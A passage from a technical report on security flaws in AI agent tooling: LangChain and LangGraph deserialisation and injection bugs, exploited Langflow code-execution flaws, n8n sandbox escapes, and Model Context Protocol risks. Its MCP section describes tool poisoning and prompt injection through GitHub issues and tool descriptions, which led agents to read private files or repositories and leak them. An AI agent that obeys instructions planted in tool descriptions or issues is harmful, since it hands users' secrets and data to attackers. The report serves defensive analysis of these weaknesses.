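LangChain also wrote in December 2025 that the injection might not count as a privilege escalation, because users who can choose filter keys probably already have legitimate access to the checkpoint database. The chain weakens that argument, since permission to search a database is much narrower than permission to run programs on the server. The advisory mentions arbitrary database queries and bypassed access controls, but not code execution. TechRadar's *'Each vulnerability exposes a different class of enterprise data'* likewise describes the injection and two LangChain flaws as exposing conversation histories, secrets and files.

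The loader's low score is defensible. Fixing either flaw stops the attack, and LangChain released the SQLite fix three weeks after Porat reported the flaws. When LangChain published the loader advisory in March 2026, it said it knew of no practical way to exploit the loader in existing deployments. That was fair for anyone who had installed the December update, but a team that had postponed it because a score of 7.3 didn't look urgent might still have had both flaws.

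Vulnerability chaining is a known problem, and the *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* has a section on it. But a CVE entry normally covers one flaw, so a team that sorts its updates by score will see two middling entries for two different packages. To notice the connection, someone has to check what access each flaw requires and whether another flaw provides it. CISA had recorded no exploitation of either flaw when it assessed the injection in December and the loader in March.

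### A reserved key in ordinary data

Porat also discovered LangGrinch (CVE-2025-68664) and reported it to LangChain in December 2025 as a researcher at Cyata. The flaw is in `langchain-core`, the library that LangChain's other packages depend on. The model could write the harmful data, so an attacker needed neither database access nor an exposed search function.

When LangChain saves one of its own objects, it writes a dictionary (a set of named values) with the key `lc`. When it loads a dictionary with this key, it rebuilds the object the dictionary describes. Ordinary data can also contain the key, either by chance or because an attacker put it there. LangChain's saving functions failed to escape such data (mark it as plain data), so LangChain would load the attacker's data as one of its own objects.

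Cyata says the omission went unnoticed for two and a half years. People who look for deserialisation flaws usually study the loading code, but this mistake was a missing line in the saving code.

A model's reply can include fields besides its text, such as `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`, and prompt injection can influence what goes into them. LangChain saves and reloads these fields during routine work, for example when it streams events to another part of the application or keeps a message history. An application could therefore be vulnerable even if it never loaded a stranger's file, because it trusted data that it had saved itself. LangChain's advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), lists twelve affected uses, including version 1 of its event streaming but not version 2.

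The most serious confirmed result was the theft of secrets. Developers commonly keep API keys and database passwords in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. When LangChain's loader found a "secret" object, which contained the name of an environment variable, it replaced the object with that variable's value. An attacker could forge such an object and name any variable.

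Attackers then had to get the secret out. If the application added the rebuilt data to the conversation, the secret might appear in a reply. Cyata also found a method for attackers who could not see replies. One of the classes the loader was allowed to build made a web request as soon as LangChain created it, and the attacker's data could set the address and attach the secret to the request.

Code execution is less certain. The loader could build prompt templates in Jinja2, a template language that can run Python when a program fills in the template. Cyata found no way to trigger this through loading alone, so the application would have had to fill in the forged template later. SiliconANGLE's *Critical ‘LangGrinch’ vulnerability in langchain-core puts AI agent secrets at risk* (2025) reported that the flaw could lead to remote code execution under certain conditions. This is accurate, but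 readers could easily mistake it for a report of a demonstrated attack.

LangGrinch nevertheless scored 9.3, well above either flaw in the LangGraph chain that did lead to code execution. The higher score is defensible because an attacker could exploit LangGrinch over the network without an account, and the affected functions are common. But readers can't tell from the scores which of these flaws let an attacker run code.

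The repair in `langchain-core` 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 escapes dictionaries that contain the reserved key. LangChain also changed three defaults in its loading functions:

- They now build only classes on an allowlist.
- They no longer read secrets from environment variables unless the developer turns this on.
- They block Jinja2 templates.

The new defaults matter even with the escaping in place, because an application may load data saved by an older version or taken from another source. LangChain's description of the allowlist is confusing. It says the default covers only classes within `langchain-core`, but in its upgrade instructions it says that connectors for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which come in separate packages, will still load without changes. Developers who need a strict limit should name the permitted classes themselves, as LangChain recommends.

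PYSEC-2026-373 gives only 0.3.81 as the fixed version, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) also lists versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5 as vulnerable. LangChain's JavaScript library had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-68665.

### File paths in a saved prompt

LangChain can also load a prompt from a saved configuration, which holds either the prompt's text or the path of a file containing it. In CVE-2026-34070, a path traversal vulnerability, the `load_prompt` functions opened whatever path the configuration gave. An absolute path, or one that used `..` to reach a parent folder, could lead to files the developer had not meant to share.

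The functions did check file extensions, requiring `.txt` for templates and JSON or YAML for examples. Some valuable files were still exposed, because cloud systems often store passwords as text files and login details as JSON. LangChain's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions*, lists low-code AI builders among the exposed applications because their users may supply prompt configurations. Developers who load only their own prompts face little risk. The flaw lets an attacker read files but not execute code, and the attack doesn't depend on what a model does.

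Version 1.2.22 of `langchain-core` rejects both kinds of path unless the developer explicitly allows them. The functions were already undocumented and left over from an older design, and LangChain plans to remove them in version 2.0.0. CodSpeed's *fix(core): backport path-traversal fix to v0.3* shows that LangChain also merged the fix into its older 0.3 series.

Other companies' products contained the same code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026) links to separate Red Hat updates for Ansible Automation Platform 2.5 and OpenShift AI 3.3. Customers using those products may not have known that they were running LangChain.

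## Flow-builder servers reachable from the internet

An attacker needed two flaws and an application with an unusual search feature to run code through LangGraph's checkpoints. An attacker can need much less to run code on a visual flow builder, because these tools normally run code that users send to the server. Langflow, for example, lets users write their own components in Python. The server executes that Python when it builds a flow, and it also has an endpoint (an address that accepts one kind of request) for checking a component's code.

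Login checks are unusually important in Langflow because any user can run Python with the permissions of the server process. If an endpoint that handles component code doesn't check the login, an outsider can do the same. A missing check on one page of a shop's website, by comparison, might let an outsider see another customer's orders.

Until recently, a new Langflow server didn't ask for a password. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), automatic login was still on by default in version 1.12.8, from October 2026. This setting signs every visitor in as a superuser with full administrative rights, although a note in the source code recommends it only for development. Even so, the security company Horizon3.ai found in 2025 that most Langflow servers on the internet had authentication turned on, according to Help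 Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025).

### Two routes to the same function

Horizon3.ai also found CVE-2025-3248, the only Langflow flaw that attackers were known to have exploited before 2026. The endpoint for checking component code ran the code with `exec()`, a Python function that executes text as a program, and required no login, even when authentication was turned on. Langflow fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0 in late March 2025. Another researcher published a working exploit on 9 April, and within days the SANS Technology Institute's honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) received scans for the flaw. CISA added it to the KEV catalog in early May.

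The fix required users to log in before using the endpoint, but the endpoint still ran whatever it received. Horizon3.ai noted that an ordinary user could still exploit it to become a superuser, though ordinary users could already do so in other ways. More than a year later, IBM, which owns Langflow's main developer, classed the same behaviour as a critical flaw, CVE-2026-8481. According to IBM's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), any logged-in user could run system commands through the endpoint in versions up to 1.10.0.

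On a server with automatic login, every visitor is a logged-in user. In August 2026, CISA added CVE-2026-9198 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Field Effect, a security company, describes the flaw as an authentication bypass combined with code execution. A post on X, which Intruder reproduces, identifies the two parts as automatic login and CVE-2026-8481. If that is right, attackers in 2026 were using the endpoint that version 1.3.0 had restricted to logged-in users.

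The researcher Aviral Srivastava found another route to `exec()` in February 2026 (CVE-2026-33017). Langflow users can make a flow public so that people without accounts can run it, which is why the endpoint for public flows has no login check. But a request to that endpoint could include a complete flow definition, and Langflow then built that definition, including any Python in it, instead of the one in its database. Xakep.ru's *Агент ноль-ноль-дырка* (2026), a Russian analysis of the code, points out that swapping in a definition this way is useful for debugging.

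According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026), Srivastava argued that a login check would break public flows, and that Langflow should instead stop accepting definitions from callers. Langflow made this change in version 1.9.0. It was a better repair than the one from 2025 because it removed the dangerous input for everyone. Langflow's advisory lists 1.8.1 as the last affected version, but Xakep.ru demonstrates the flaw using the source code of 1.8.2, so anyone running 1.8.2 should upgrade to 1.9.0 or later.

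A public flow can also contain components that normally run code. Langflow's blocklist of such components omitted several agents. Outsiders could therefore still execute code through the public endpoint in versions up to 1.10.1, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026). IBM scored this flaw lower, at 8.1, because it is harder to exploit. The blocklist in Semantic Kernel's hotel search failed in the same way.

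### Twenty hours from advisory to attack

Langflow published its advisory for CVE-2026-33017 on the evening of 17 March 2026, when only a development version contained the fix. Within hours, Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up vulnerable Langflow servers as honeypots across several cloud providers and regions. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports the first exploitation attempt at 16:04 UTC on 18 March, about 20 hours after the advisory. Attacks came from six IP addresses over the first 48 hours.

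Sysdig divides the activity into three phases:

- In hours 20 to 21, four addresses sent nearly identical code that ran a harmless command and reported the result to an outside service, which told the sender that the server was vulnerable. The requests named Nuclei, an open-source scanner. Its official collection had no test for this flaw, so someone had probably written a private one.
- In hours 21 to 24, attackers used their own Python scripts to list folders and read the server's list of user accounts. One tried to install a second program from a server that was already set up to deliver it.
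- In hours 24 to 30, an attacker copied the environment variables, searched for databases and settings files, and read the settings files that contained application secrets.

On a typical Langflow server, the environment variables include database logins, cloud credentials and API keys, for example for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

There may have been far fewer than six attackers. Sysdig thinks one operator probably controlled the first four addresses. The other two sent stolen data to the same machine, so one operator may have controlled both.

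Sysdig found no public exploit on GitHub at the time of the first attack. It concludes that attackers built theirs from the advisory, which named the endpoint and explained how a flow definition could carry code. This is plausible, since Srivastava says a single web request is enough to exploit the flaw. However, Langflow is open source, so attackers could also have studied the code change that fixed it. The advisory also helped defenders, because operators who had no stable release to install needed to know which endpoint to block.

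CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 25 March and gave US federal agencies until 8 April to deal with it, according to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*. That is a short deadline for a government, but attackers had a three-week head start. Sysdig cites a median of about 20 days for organisations to install a patch.

The honeypots are good evidence of what attackers tried, but not of how many real servers they broke into. Sysdig claims in its headline that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours", but the post identifies no victims except its own decoys. It also doesn't report the number of honeypots or whether anyone later used the stolen credentials. Twenty hours is an upper limit on the time to the first attack anywhere, because attackers may have hit other servers before Sysdig's.

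Sysdig sells software that detects attacks in progress, and the post recommends it on the grounds that patching is too slow, so the company has a reason to stress the short interval. Still, it published exact times and source addresses, which other operators can compare with their own logs.

### Upload names, the validator again, and version 1.13.0

CVE-2026-5027 was a flaw in Langflow's file upload. Langflow used the file name in the request without checking it, so an attacker could put `..` in the name to save the file in any folder where the server process had write permission. As with Semantic Kernel's download helper, the attacker could choose a location from which the server would later run the file.

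According to The Stack, the security company Tenable reported this flaw in January 2026, and Langflow's maintainers took months to acknowledge and fix it. Version 1.9.0 contains the fix. On 9 June VulnCheck, which sells information about exploited vulnerabilities, announced that attackers had used the flaw to write what looked like test files to its decoys.

*Same Target, Different Playbooks*, a later VulnCheck account by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, describes a much more serious attack that began before that announcement. One decoy ran Langflow 1.6.9 with automatic login on. An attacker took control of it on 20 May, eight days after it went online, and installed remote-access software and a program to collect credentials. Ten days after the break-in, that program ran for about 20 seconds and sent what it found to an outside server.

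CVE-2026-0768 is another flaw in the code validator. According to the official description in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026), the flaw is in the "validate endpoint", apparently the same one as in CVE-2025-3248, and gives an attacker full control of the machine without a login. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* lists all versions up to 1.4.2 as affected, including releases made after the 2025 fix. Neither source explains how an attacker would get past the login added in version 1.3.0, but automatic login is one possible explanation.

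Langflow's maintainers had plenty of warning about this flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to vendors, received the report in July 2025 and published it in January 2026, before the flaw had been fixed. By about the start of September, VulnCheck had counted more than 360 attempts against its decoys in the UK. The attackers looked for environment variables, secret keys and SSH access, which allows remote login to servers.

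On 1 September Langflow released versions 1.11.6 and 1.12.0, which validate component code more strictly. Version 1.12.0 also has a sandbox for components that execute code, but operators have to turn it on. The sandbox addresses the underlying design more directly than the earlier repairs did, because it limits what running code can do. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026) notes that Langflow had not confirmed that the new versions fixed CVE-2026-0768.

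Researchers kept finding ways to run code on Langflow without logging in. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) describes one from IBM's advisory of 24 August, in a public endpoint that other agents can use to contact Langflow. An attacker can exploit it only if the operator has switched that feature on and published an agent flow that requires no login. *Langflow OSS &lt;=1.12.2* (2026), a listing in a vulnerability scanner's catalogue, describes another, which affects versions up to 1.12.2, so the stricter validation in 1.12.0 did not prevent it.

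On 28 October IBM published a bulletin about four more flaws, which affect every Langflow version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Two score 9.8 and require no account: CVE-2026-93680, which lets an attacker bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186, which lets an attacker run code. IBM traces one of the four flaws to the way Langflow lists its tools for programs that connect through MCP, and another to an incomplete fix to an automatic-login control. IBM doesn't say whether turning off automatic login protects a server.

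Only version 1.13.0 fixes these four flaws, and IBM offers no workaround. Langflow released it on 22 October, the same day as version 1.12.8, which still has all four, so anyone who chose 1.12.8 to avoid a bigger upgrade remained vulnerable.

Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack tools, already has a module for the authentication bypass. The module lists the tools a server offers without running any code. In *Langflow*, Cornelißen (2026) found no reports of attacks as of 3 November, only six days after the bulletin.

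Version 1.13.0 also turns automatic login off by default. This may help new servers more than any of the individual fixes, because visitors no longer receive superuser access. It leaves open how much a logged-in user should be allowed to do. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation* describes custom Python components as a supported feature, but treats logged-in users' ability to run arbitrary Python through weaknesses in that feature as a security problem. The distinction hardly matters on a server with a single trusted user, but a shared server needs a sandbox as well as a login, because a login can't protect users from each other if each of them can run code as the server process.

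### Counting exposed and compromised servers

Estimates of the number of Langflow servers on the internet vary widely:

- About 470 in May 2025, down from more than 500 in early April, according to Censys, a company that scans the internet and identifies software from servers' responses.
- About 7,000 in June 2026, also from Censys, according to The Stack.
- "Hundreds" of vulnerable servers in VulnCheck's 2026 analysis, with the highest concentration in the United States.

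The first two figures count all exposed servers, including any that run current software or have a working login, and may also include other companies' honeypots. Together they suggest that the number grew about fifteenfold in a year, but neither article gives the search that Censys used, and a broader search could account for part of the increase. VulnCheck counted only servers it considered vulnerable, so its lower figure is compatible with 7,000 exposed servers. VulnCheck doesn't explain how it tested them. Sysdig infers a "large number of exposed instances" from Langflow's 145,000 stars on GitHub, which is weak evidence because people can star a project without running it.

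Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told The Stack that so many of these servers are exposed because teams set them up in 2025 to try out ideas. They often put Langflow and similar tools, such as Flowise, n8n and Dify, on public addresses so that they could show a flow to a colleague. He said many teams kept the default settings and put nobody in charge of updates. His explanation seems likely, and it implies that many companies don't know which of these servers they have.

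Attack figures are also easy to misread. VulnCheck recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three of the flaws, but all were on its own decoys, and an attacker can break into the same decoy many times. SecurityWeek described these as attacks on vulnerable "Langflow instances", which could suggest thousands of victims.

Attackers have hit at least one real organisation. SecurityWeek's *Agentic AI Used to Conduct Ransomware Attack via Langflow* reports that Sysdig investigated a ransomware attack by a group it calls JadePuffer. The group got in by exploiting CVE-2025-3248 on a Langflow server that the organisation had left open to the internet.

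In August 2026, before VulnCheck saw attacks on CVE-2026-0768, its list of exploited vulnerabilities included twelve Langflow flaws. CISA's KEV catalog contained six of them, and CISA had often added them later than VulnCheck did. For example, VulnCheck listed CVE-2025-34291 in January 2026, and CISA added it four months later, in late May. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) also warned of attacks on that flaw a week later.

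### n8n's sandboxes

n8n is a workflow automation platform that also runs its users' scripts, but it tries to keep them in a sandbox. Researchers at JFrog found two ways out, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical and High Severity n8n Sandbox Flaws Allow RCE* describes. Both require permission to create or change workflows, which many ordinary users have. A successful attacker could run commands on the server, including on n8n's own cloud service.

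The causes are similar to the one in Semantic Kernel's search filter. n8n checked the syntax tree of each script and rejected dangerous operations. In CVE-2026-1470 (score 9.9), the JavaScript check mishandled an outdated statement that the language still supports. In CVE-2026-0863 (score 8.5), the researchers combined Python's text formatting with its error handling to recover objects that the sandbox had blocked. Unlike Langflow's validator, n8n's checks were a second barrier after the login, though a flawed one.

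Techzine reports that CVE-2026-21858, an n8n flaw from January 2026, allowed a complete takeover of the server. It gives the flaw a CVSS score of 10, which is only possible if a remote attacker can exploit it without an account, so the attacker didn't need to be a workflow author.

### What is specific to AI

Many of these flaws are ordinary web flaws whose causes mostly have nothing to do with AI. Developers of any website can forget a login check or trust the name of an uploaded file. CVE-2025-34291 was another familiar mistake, an error in checking which website a request came from. None of these attacks depends on what a model does. Running users' code is also common in automation software that has no AI features.

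Many attackers also use Langflow servers as they would any other computer. *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) describes attackers still exploiting CVE-2025-3248 in July 2026 to install software that floods other websites with traffic. On another of VulnCheck's decoys, an attacker mined cryptocurrency, switched off the system's audit log and then used the machine to look for new targets.

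So far, AI is part of the cause of only a few recent flaws. In CVE-2026-13448, the components missing from Langflow's blocklist were agents that can execute code. In CVE-2026-110193, one of the four flaws in the October bulletin, a user with few privileges can get Langflow's built-in assistant to generate a component that runs operating-system commands. This attack requires an account, and a model's output is part of it, as in the hotel finder.

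The consequences have more to do with AI, because the server holds the credentials that its flows need. An attacker who copies a model key can use the model at the victim's expense. Database and cloud credentials give access to data stored outside the Langflow server. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) collects posts on X from November 2026 claiming that an attacker used the 2025 flaw on a VulnCheck decoy specifically to find keys for AI services, though nobody has confirmed this independently.

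CVE-2026-55255 let attackers try to steal credentials without running their own code. Before version 1.9.2, Langflow didn't check who owned a flow, an ordinary web flaw that let a logged-in user run another user's flow by sending its ID. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Sysdig saw an attacker run other users' flows with a prompt asking for their API keys.

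The same attacker put much more effort into CVE-2026-33017, which gives control of the whole server. On a server with one user, an attacker with that control gains nothing more from the ownership flaw. The ownership flaw is more dangerous on a hosted service that runs each customer's code in a separate sandbox. An attacker who runs code there is still confined to one sandbox, but can use the ownership flaw to make the service run another customer's flow with that customer's credentials.

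Installing a patched version of Langflow doesn't revoke credentials that an attacker has already copied. Cornelißen therefore advises anyone whose Langflow server was open to the internet to treat the keys stored on it as stolen and replace them.

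## Tool servers connected through the Model Context Protocol

An agent can also use tools that run in someone else's program. In the invoice example, the company that makes the orders database might publish a small program that offers order searches as a tool, so the office agent's developer doesn't have to write one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the messages between such a program, called an MCP server, and the agent's software, called the client. The same server works with any agent that supports the protocol.

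Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The project's main software development kits (SDKs) get nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to the release post for the current specification, dated 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The number of users is lower, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

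### From connection to tool call

A client connects to a server in one of two ways. It can launch a local server as a subprocess and exchange messages with it through the subprocess's standard input and output streams. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes this transport, which is named after those streams. For a remote server, the client sends HTTP requests to a web address.

Earlier versions of MCP required an opening handshake. The July 2026 version dropped it, so each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A client may first ask what the server supports. A client that also works with older servers should ask first and fall back to the handshake if it gets no usable answer.

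The client then requests the list of tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server returns a name, a description and an argument schema for each tool. The server may also add annotations, which are hints about a tool's behaviour, such as whether the tool only reads data. The framework puts these descriptions in the prompt, as it does for the developer's own tools.

When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it uses "SHOULD" rather than "MUST", so a client that never asks for approval still complies.

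Tool names only have to be unique within one server. If two servers both offer a tool called "search", the client needs a way to tell them apart, such as a prefix. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, warns that clients often lack a way to do this, and that a malicious server can then take over calls meant for a legitimate tool.

### Local and remote servers

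A local server that communicates only through its input and output streams doesn't need a login, because only the client that started it can send it messages. But it runs on the user's machine with the client's privileges, and it usually gets its passwords and keys from environment variables. A malicious local server can therefore read the user's files without any action by the model.

A remote server runs on its operator's machine and has access only to what the client sends. The operator has to worry about who else can reach it, as with Langflow. Some local servers have both problems because they accept HTTP requests on the user's machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious web page may be able to reach such a server through DNS rebinding, a trick that makes the browser treat a local address as part of the attacker's website.

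### Commands from a configuration entry or a server

The client starts a local server by running a command, which it normally reads from a configuration entry. Anyone who can change that entry can choose what the client runs. An attacker might share a ready-made configuration containing a malicious command, or find an application that lets outsiders fill in the entry. Attackers could use the same feature to execute code in Langflow.

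The MCP project's guidance says that clients that install a local server with one click must show the user the exact command in full and get explicit approval. It also recommends a sandbox with few privileges. The sandbox is probably more useful than the approval prompt, because many users can't judge a long command.

CVE-2025-6514 let a malicious remote server run commands on a user's computer. The flaw was in mcp-remote, an adapter that lets clients built for local servers connect to remote ones. When a remote server requires a login, it gives the client the address of a login page to open. The adapter passed this address to the operating system unsafely, so a command placed in the address could run. The attack worked as soon as the user connected to the malicious server, before the model had called any tool. JFrog's researchers disclosed the flaw in July 2025 with a severity score of 9.6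 out of 10, and version 0.1.16 fixed it.

The Model Context Protocol now addresses this type of attack. Clients must reject login addresses that don't begin with `http://` or `https://`, and they must not use a command shell to open any login address.

### Servers without authentication

The NSA found that many MCP implementations have no authentication. Those that have it often give every user the same rights, so someone who only needs to read records can also delete them.

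CVE-2025-49596 was a flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool developers use to test servers. The tool has a web interface and a local proxy that starts the server being tested. The proxy didn't check who had sent a request, so an outsider who could get a request to it could make it launch a command on the developer's machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. The NSA attributes it to "unverified inputs", but the official CVE description cites the lack of authentication between the interface and the proxy. The difference matters for the repair because a tool that has to start programs can't simply reject commands.

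Under the current specification, authorisation is still optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that implementations using HTTP "SHOULD" follow its scheme, which is based on OAuth 2.1. OAuth lets a user give a program access to an account without handing over the password. A login service issues the program a token, and the program presents the token with its requests. For implementations that adopt the scheme, the main rules are strict:

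- The client must send its token with every HTTP request, and never as part of the web address.
- When the client asks for a token, it must name the server on which it intends to use it.
- The server must check that the login service issued the token for that server.
- The server must not accept any other tokens or pass them on to other services.

Local servers that use input and output streams should not follow this scheme and should take credentials from their environment instead.

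The specification is not entirely consistent. Its rules for tools require servers to "implement proper access controls", yet a server without any authorisation can comply with its rules for authorisation. A public weather service can reasonably do without a login. For the orders database, the developer has to decide what "proper" means. A valid token is not enough, because the server also has to check whether the employee may see that particular supplier's orders.

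### Instructions in a tool description

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a tool's description, an attack it called tool poisoning. In its main example, a malicious server offered a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's machine, including a login key, and pass their contents in an extra argument. The coding agent Cursor followed these instructions. Its approval window showed a simplified view of the call, so the user was unlikely to notice the stolen data.

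The attack is a form of indirect prompt injection, but a poisoned tool description is in the prompt from the start, whereas a malicious web page works only if the agent fetches it. The model also can't disregard tool descriptions, because it has to follow them to use the tools.

A poisoned tool can also make an agent misuse tools from other servers. The NSA describes a demonstration, also by Invariant Labs, in which a user had connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description led the agent to fetch WhatsApp messages through the trusted server and hand them over. The trusted server received a valid request from its usual client, so its login check didn't stop the theft. An agent connected to several servers is only as safe as the least trustworthy of them, unless the framework restricts what one server's text can make the agent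 do with another server's tools.

Chu lists data theft through tool descriptions among three "production incidents", but describes only what a malicious server can do and names no victim. Invariant Labs' demonstrations are better evidence because they show that the attack worked on particular products in 2025, though not how often it would work on current models.

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This warning covers only annotations, although attackers have used the description field. Perhaps it leaves out descriptions because there seemed to be no way to apply the same rule to text that the model has to read. The specification also recommends showing users a tool's inputs before each call, which would have exposed the extra argument in Invariant Labs' first example to a user who read the inputs in full.

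### Descriptions that change after approval

Reviewing a tool description once isn't enough, because the server can send a different one later. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The NSA says an approved server can often change its capabilities or data access without new approval.

The specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time, which can happen for ordinary reasons such as a new feature. Servers that support change notifications should notify subscribed clients of a change, but a malicious server can choose not to do so. The specification also prohibits the set of tools from changing as a side effect of other requests. A server that switches tool descriptions after a certain number of uses arguably breaks this rule, but a malicious server can ignore it.

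The client is in a better position to prevent the attack. It can store the description and schema that the user approved, compare them with each new tool list, and ask for approval again if anything differs. The Model Context Protocol specification doesn't include this check in its recommendations for user approval. The check also adds a prompt whenever an honest developer corrects a spelling mistake, and users who see too many prompts will stop reading them.

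Comparing tool descriptions can't detect a change in what a tool does. A remote server's operator can replace its code at any time without changing the description. A local server can change with an update, as when a later version of the postmark-mcp email package began sending copies of users' messages to an outsider. Users can keep a local server, but not a remote one, at a version they have reviewed.

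### Servers that lend out their own access

Suppose the orders server has a database login that can read every order, and it answers requests from any employee. An employee who is allowed to see only one region's orders can then get the rest through the agent. Security engineers call such a server a confused deputy, a program with broad rights that uses them for someone who has fewer. Corgea points out that a manipulated model can exploit a confused deputy just as a user can.

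Users of GitHub's MCP server gave it blanket access to act for them, which could include reading and writing all their public and private repositories. Invariant Labs showed in May 2025 that a stranger could exploit this access by filing an issue in a user's public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the issues, instructions hidden in the stranger's issue made it copy information from a private repository into the public one. The user was authorized to read the private code and the stranger was not, but the server had no way to detect that the request came from the stranger.

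The NSA blames the lack of permissions limited to particular repositories or operations. A token limited to the public repository couldn't have given access to the private one. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a setup for GitHub's automated workflows that goes further, in which the MCP server can only read, a separate job with its own permissions handles writing, and an allowlist determines which tools the agent can see.

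A different version of the problem affects MCP servers that act as a proxy for another company's service. It arises from how the proxy handles the user's consent:

1. The proxy registers with the service once and uses that single identity for all its clients.
2. A user approves the proxy, and the service leaves a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
3. An attacker registers a client of their own with the proxy and sends the user a link that starts a new login.
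4. The service finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The proxy sends the resulting login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and gains the user's access.

The attack also requires a proxy that doesn't ask for consent separately for each client. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires this consent and an exact check of the address that receives the code. The July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration, which lets the attacker register a client in the third step. However, proxies that still support it remain exposed if they skip the consent check.

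The ban on passing tokens along addresses a related shortcut, in which a server forwards the client's token to another service. That service may wrongly treat the token as already checked. Its logs may also attribute the request to the wrong party, which makes later investigation harder.

### The dispute over launching commands

In 2026 the security company OX Security claimed that the local transport itself was a "critical, systemic" vulnerability. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* summarises OX's argument that the SDKs run any command they receive without checking it, so developers who build on them inherit the risk if outside input can reach the command. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, OX found the same kind of flaw in Langflow, Flowise, LiteLLM, Cursor, Windsurf and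 other products.

Anthropic declined to change the design and told OX that the behaviour was "expected". Claw Times, citing The Register and Infosecurity Magazine, adds that Anthropic considers sanitising input the developer's job. The security company ARMO also disagreed with OX, arguing that the local transport is no more dangerous than `git clone` or `npm install`, which programmers routinely use to download other people's code, and that teams should treat MCP servers with the same caution as any other dependency.

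As in the disagreement over who should validate a tool's arguments, the two positions differ on who should make the fix. The SDK maintainers should make it if OX is right, but if Anthropic is right, every developer who uses the SDKs has to work out whether outsiders can influence the command. When a developer gets this wrong, the product's users remain exposed until that product is fixed.

Anthropic's argument is stronger here than it would have been for Semantic Kernel's hotel search. The command for starting a local server is supposed to run as code, whereas a city name is not, and an SDK has no obvious way to distinguish a safe command from a harmful one. ARMO's comparison with `npm install` fits a programmer who chooses a server and installs it on their own laptop. It fits badly when one person enters the command and someone else's machine runs it, since few websites let visitors choose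 what `npm install` downloads.

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post highly critical of Anthropic, lists the four changes that OX proposed:

- SDKs would start servers only from a manifest, a file that describes the server, and would not accept arbitrary command strings.
- An allowlist would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using arguments that can vary.
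- Marketplaces for MCP servers would require security manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

The allowlist would achieve less than it appears to, because developers commonly start servers with general-purpose programs such as Python, which run whatever code their arguments specify. The "dangerous mode" would be difficult to implement, because an SDK receives a finished command and can't easily identify which parts came from outside. Manifests look like the most effective of the four, provided outsiders can't supply them too. But they would break many existing configurations, which may be one reason for Anthropic's reluctance.

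The July 2026 specification still has the client launch a local server as a subprocess, so for now the responsibility stays with application developers. The project's rule about showing the command and asking for approval protects someone who installs a server on their own computer, but it does little for a shared web application, where the person who approves the command may be the attacker.

The NSA partly supports both sides. It calls the protocol's original design "flexible and underspecified", but most of its recommendations are for organisations that build or run MCP software. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* notes that the specification acknowledges MCP can open paths to code execution. The article also says the protocol cannot enforce its own principles on consent and tool safety. Anthropic no longer owns MCP, so the project's other maintainers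 would also have to agree to any change to the SDKs.

### How many public servers have these flaws

Surveys of MCP servers measure different things, so their results can't be combined into one rate. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 1,899 open-source servers with a general code analyser and a scanner made for MCP. It found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. Some of the servers flagged for tool poisoning may be harmless, because a scanner can flag an innocent description that contains forceful instructions. The sample also consists of published code, some of which may have few or no users.

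In July 2025 the security company Knostic reported finding 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring a login. This is strong evidence that open servers were common at the time, but Knostic didn't call the tools, and some of the servers may have required a login for calls or offered only public data. Both surveys are from 2025, when MCP was less than a year old, and predate the current authorisation rules.

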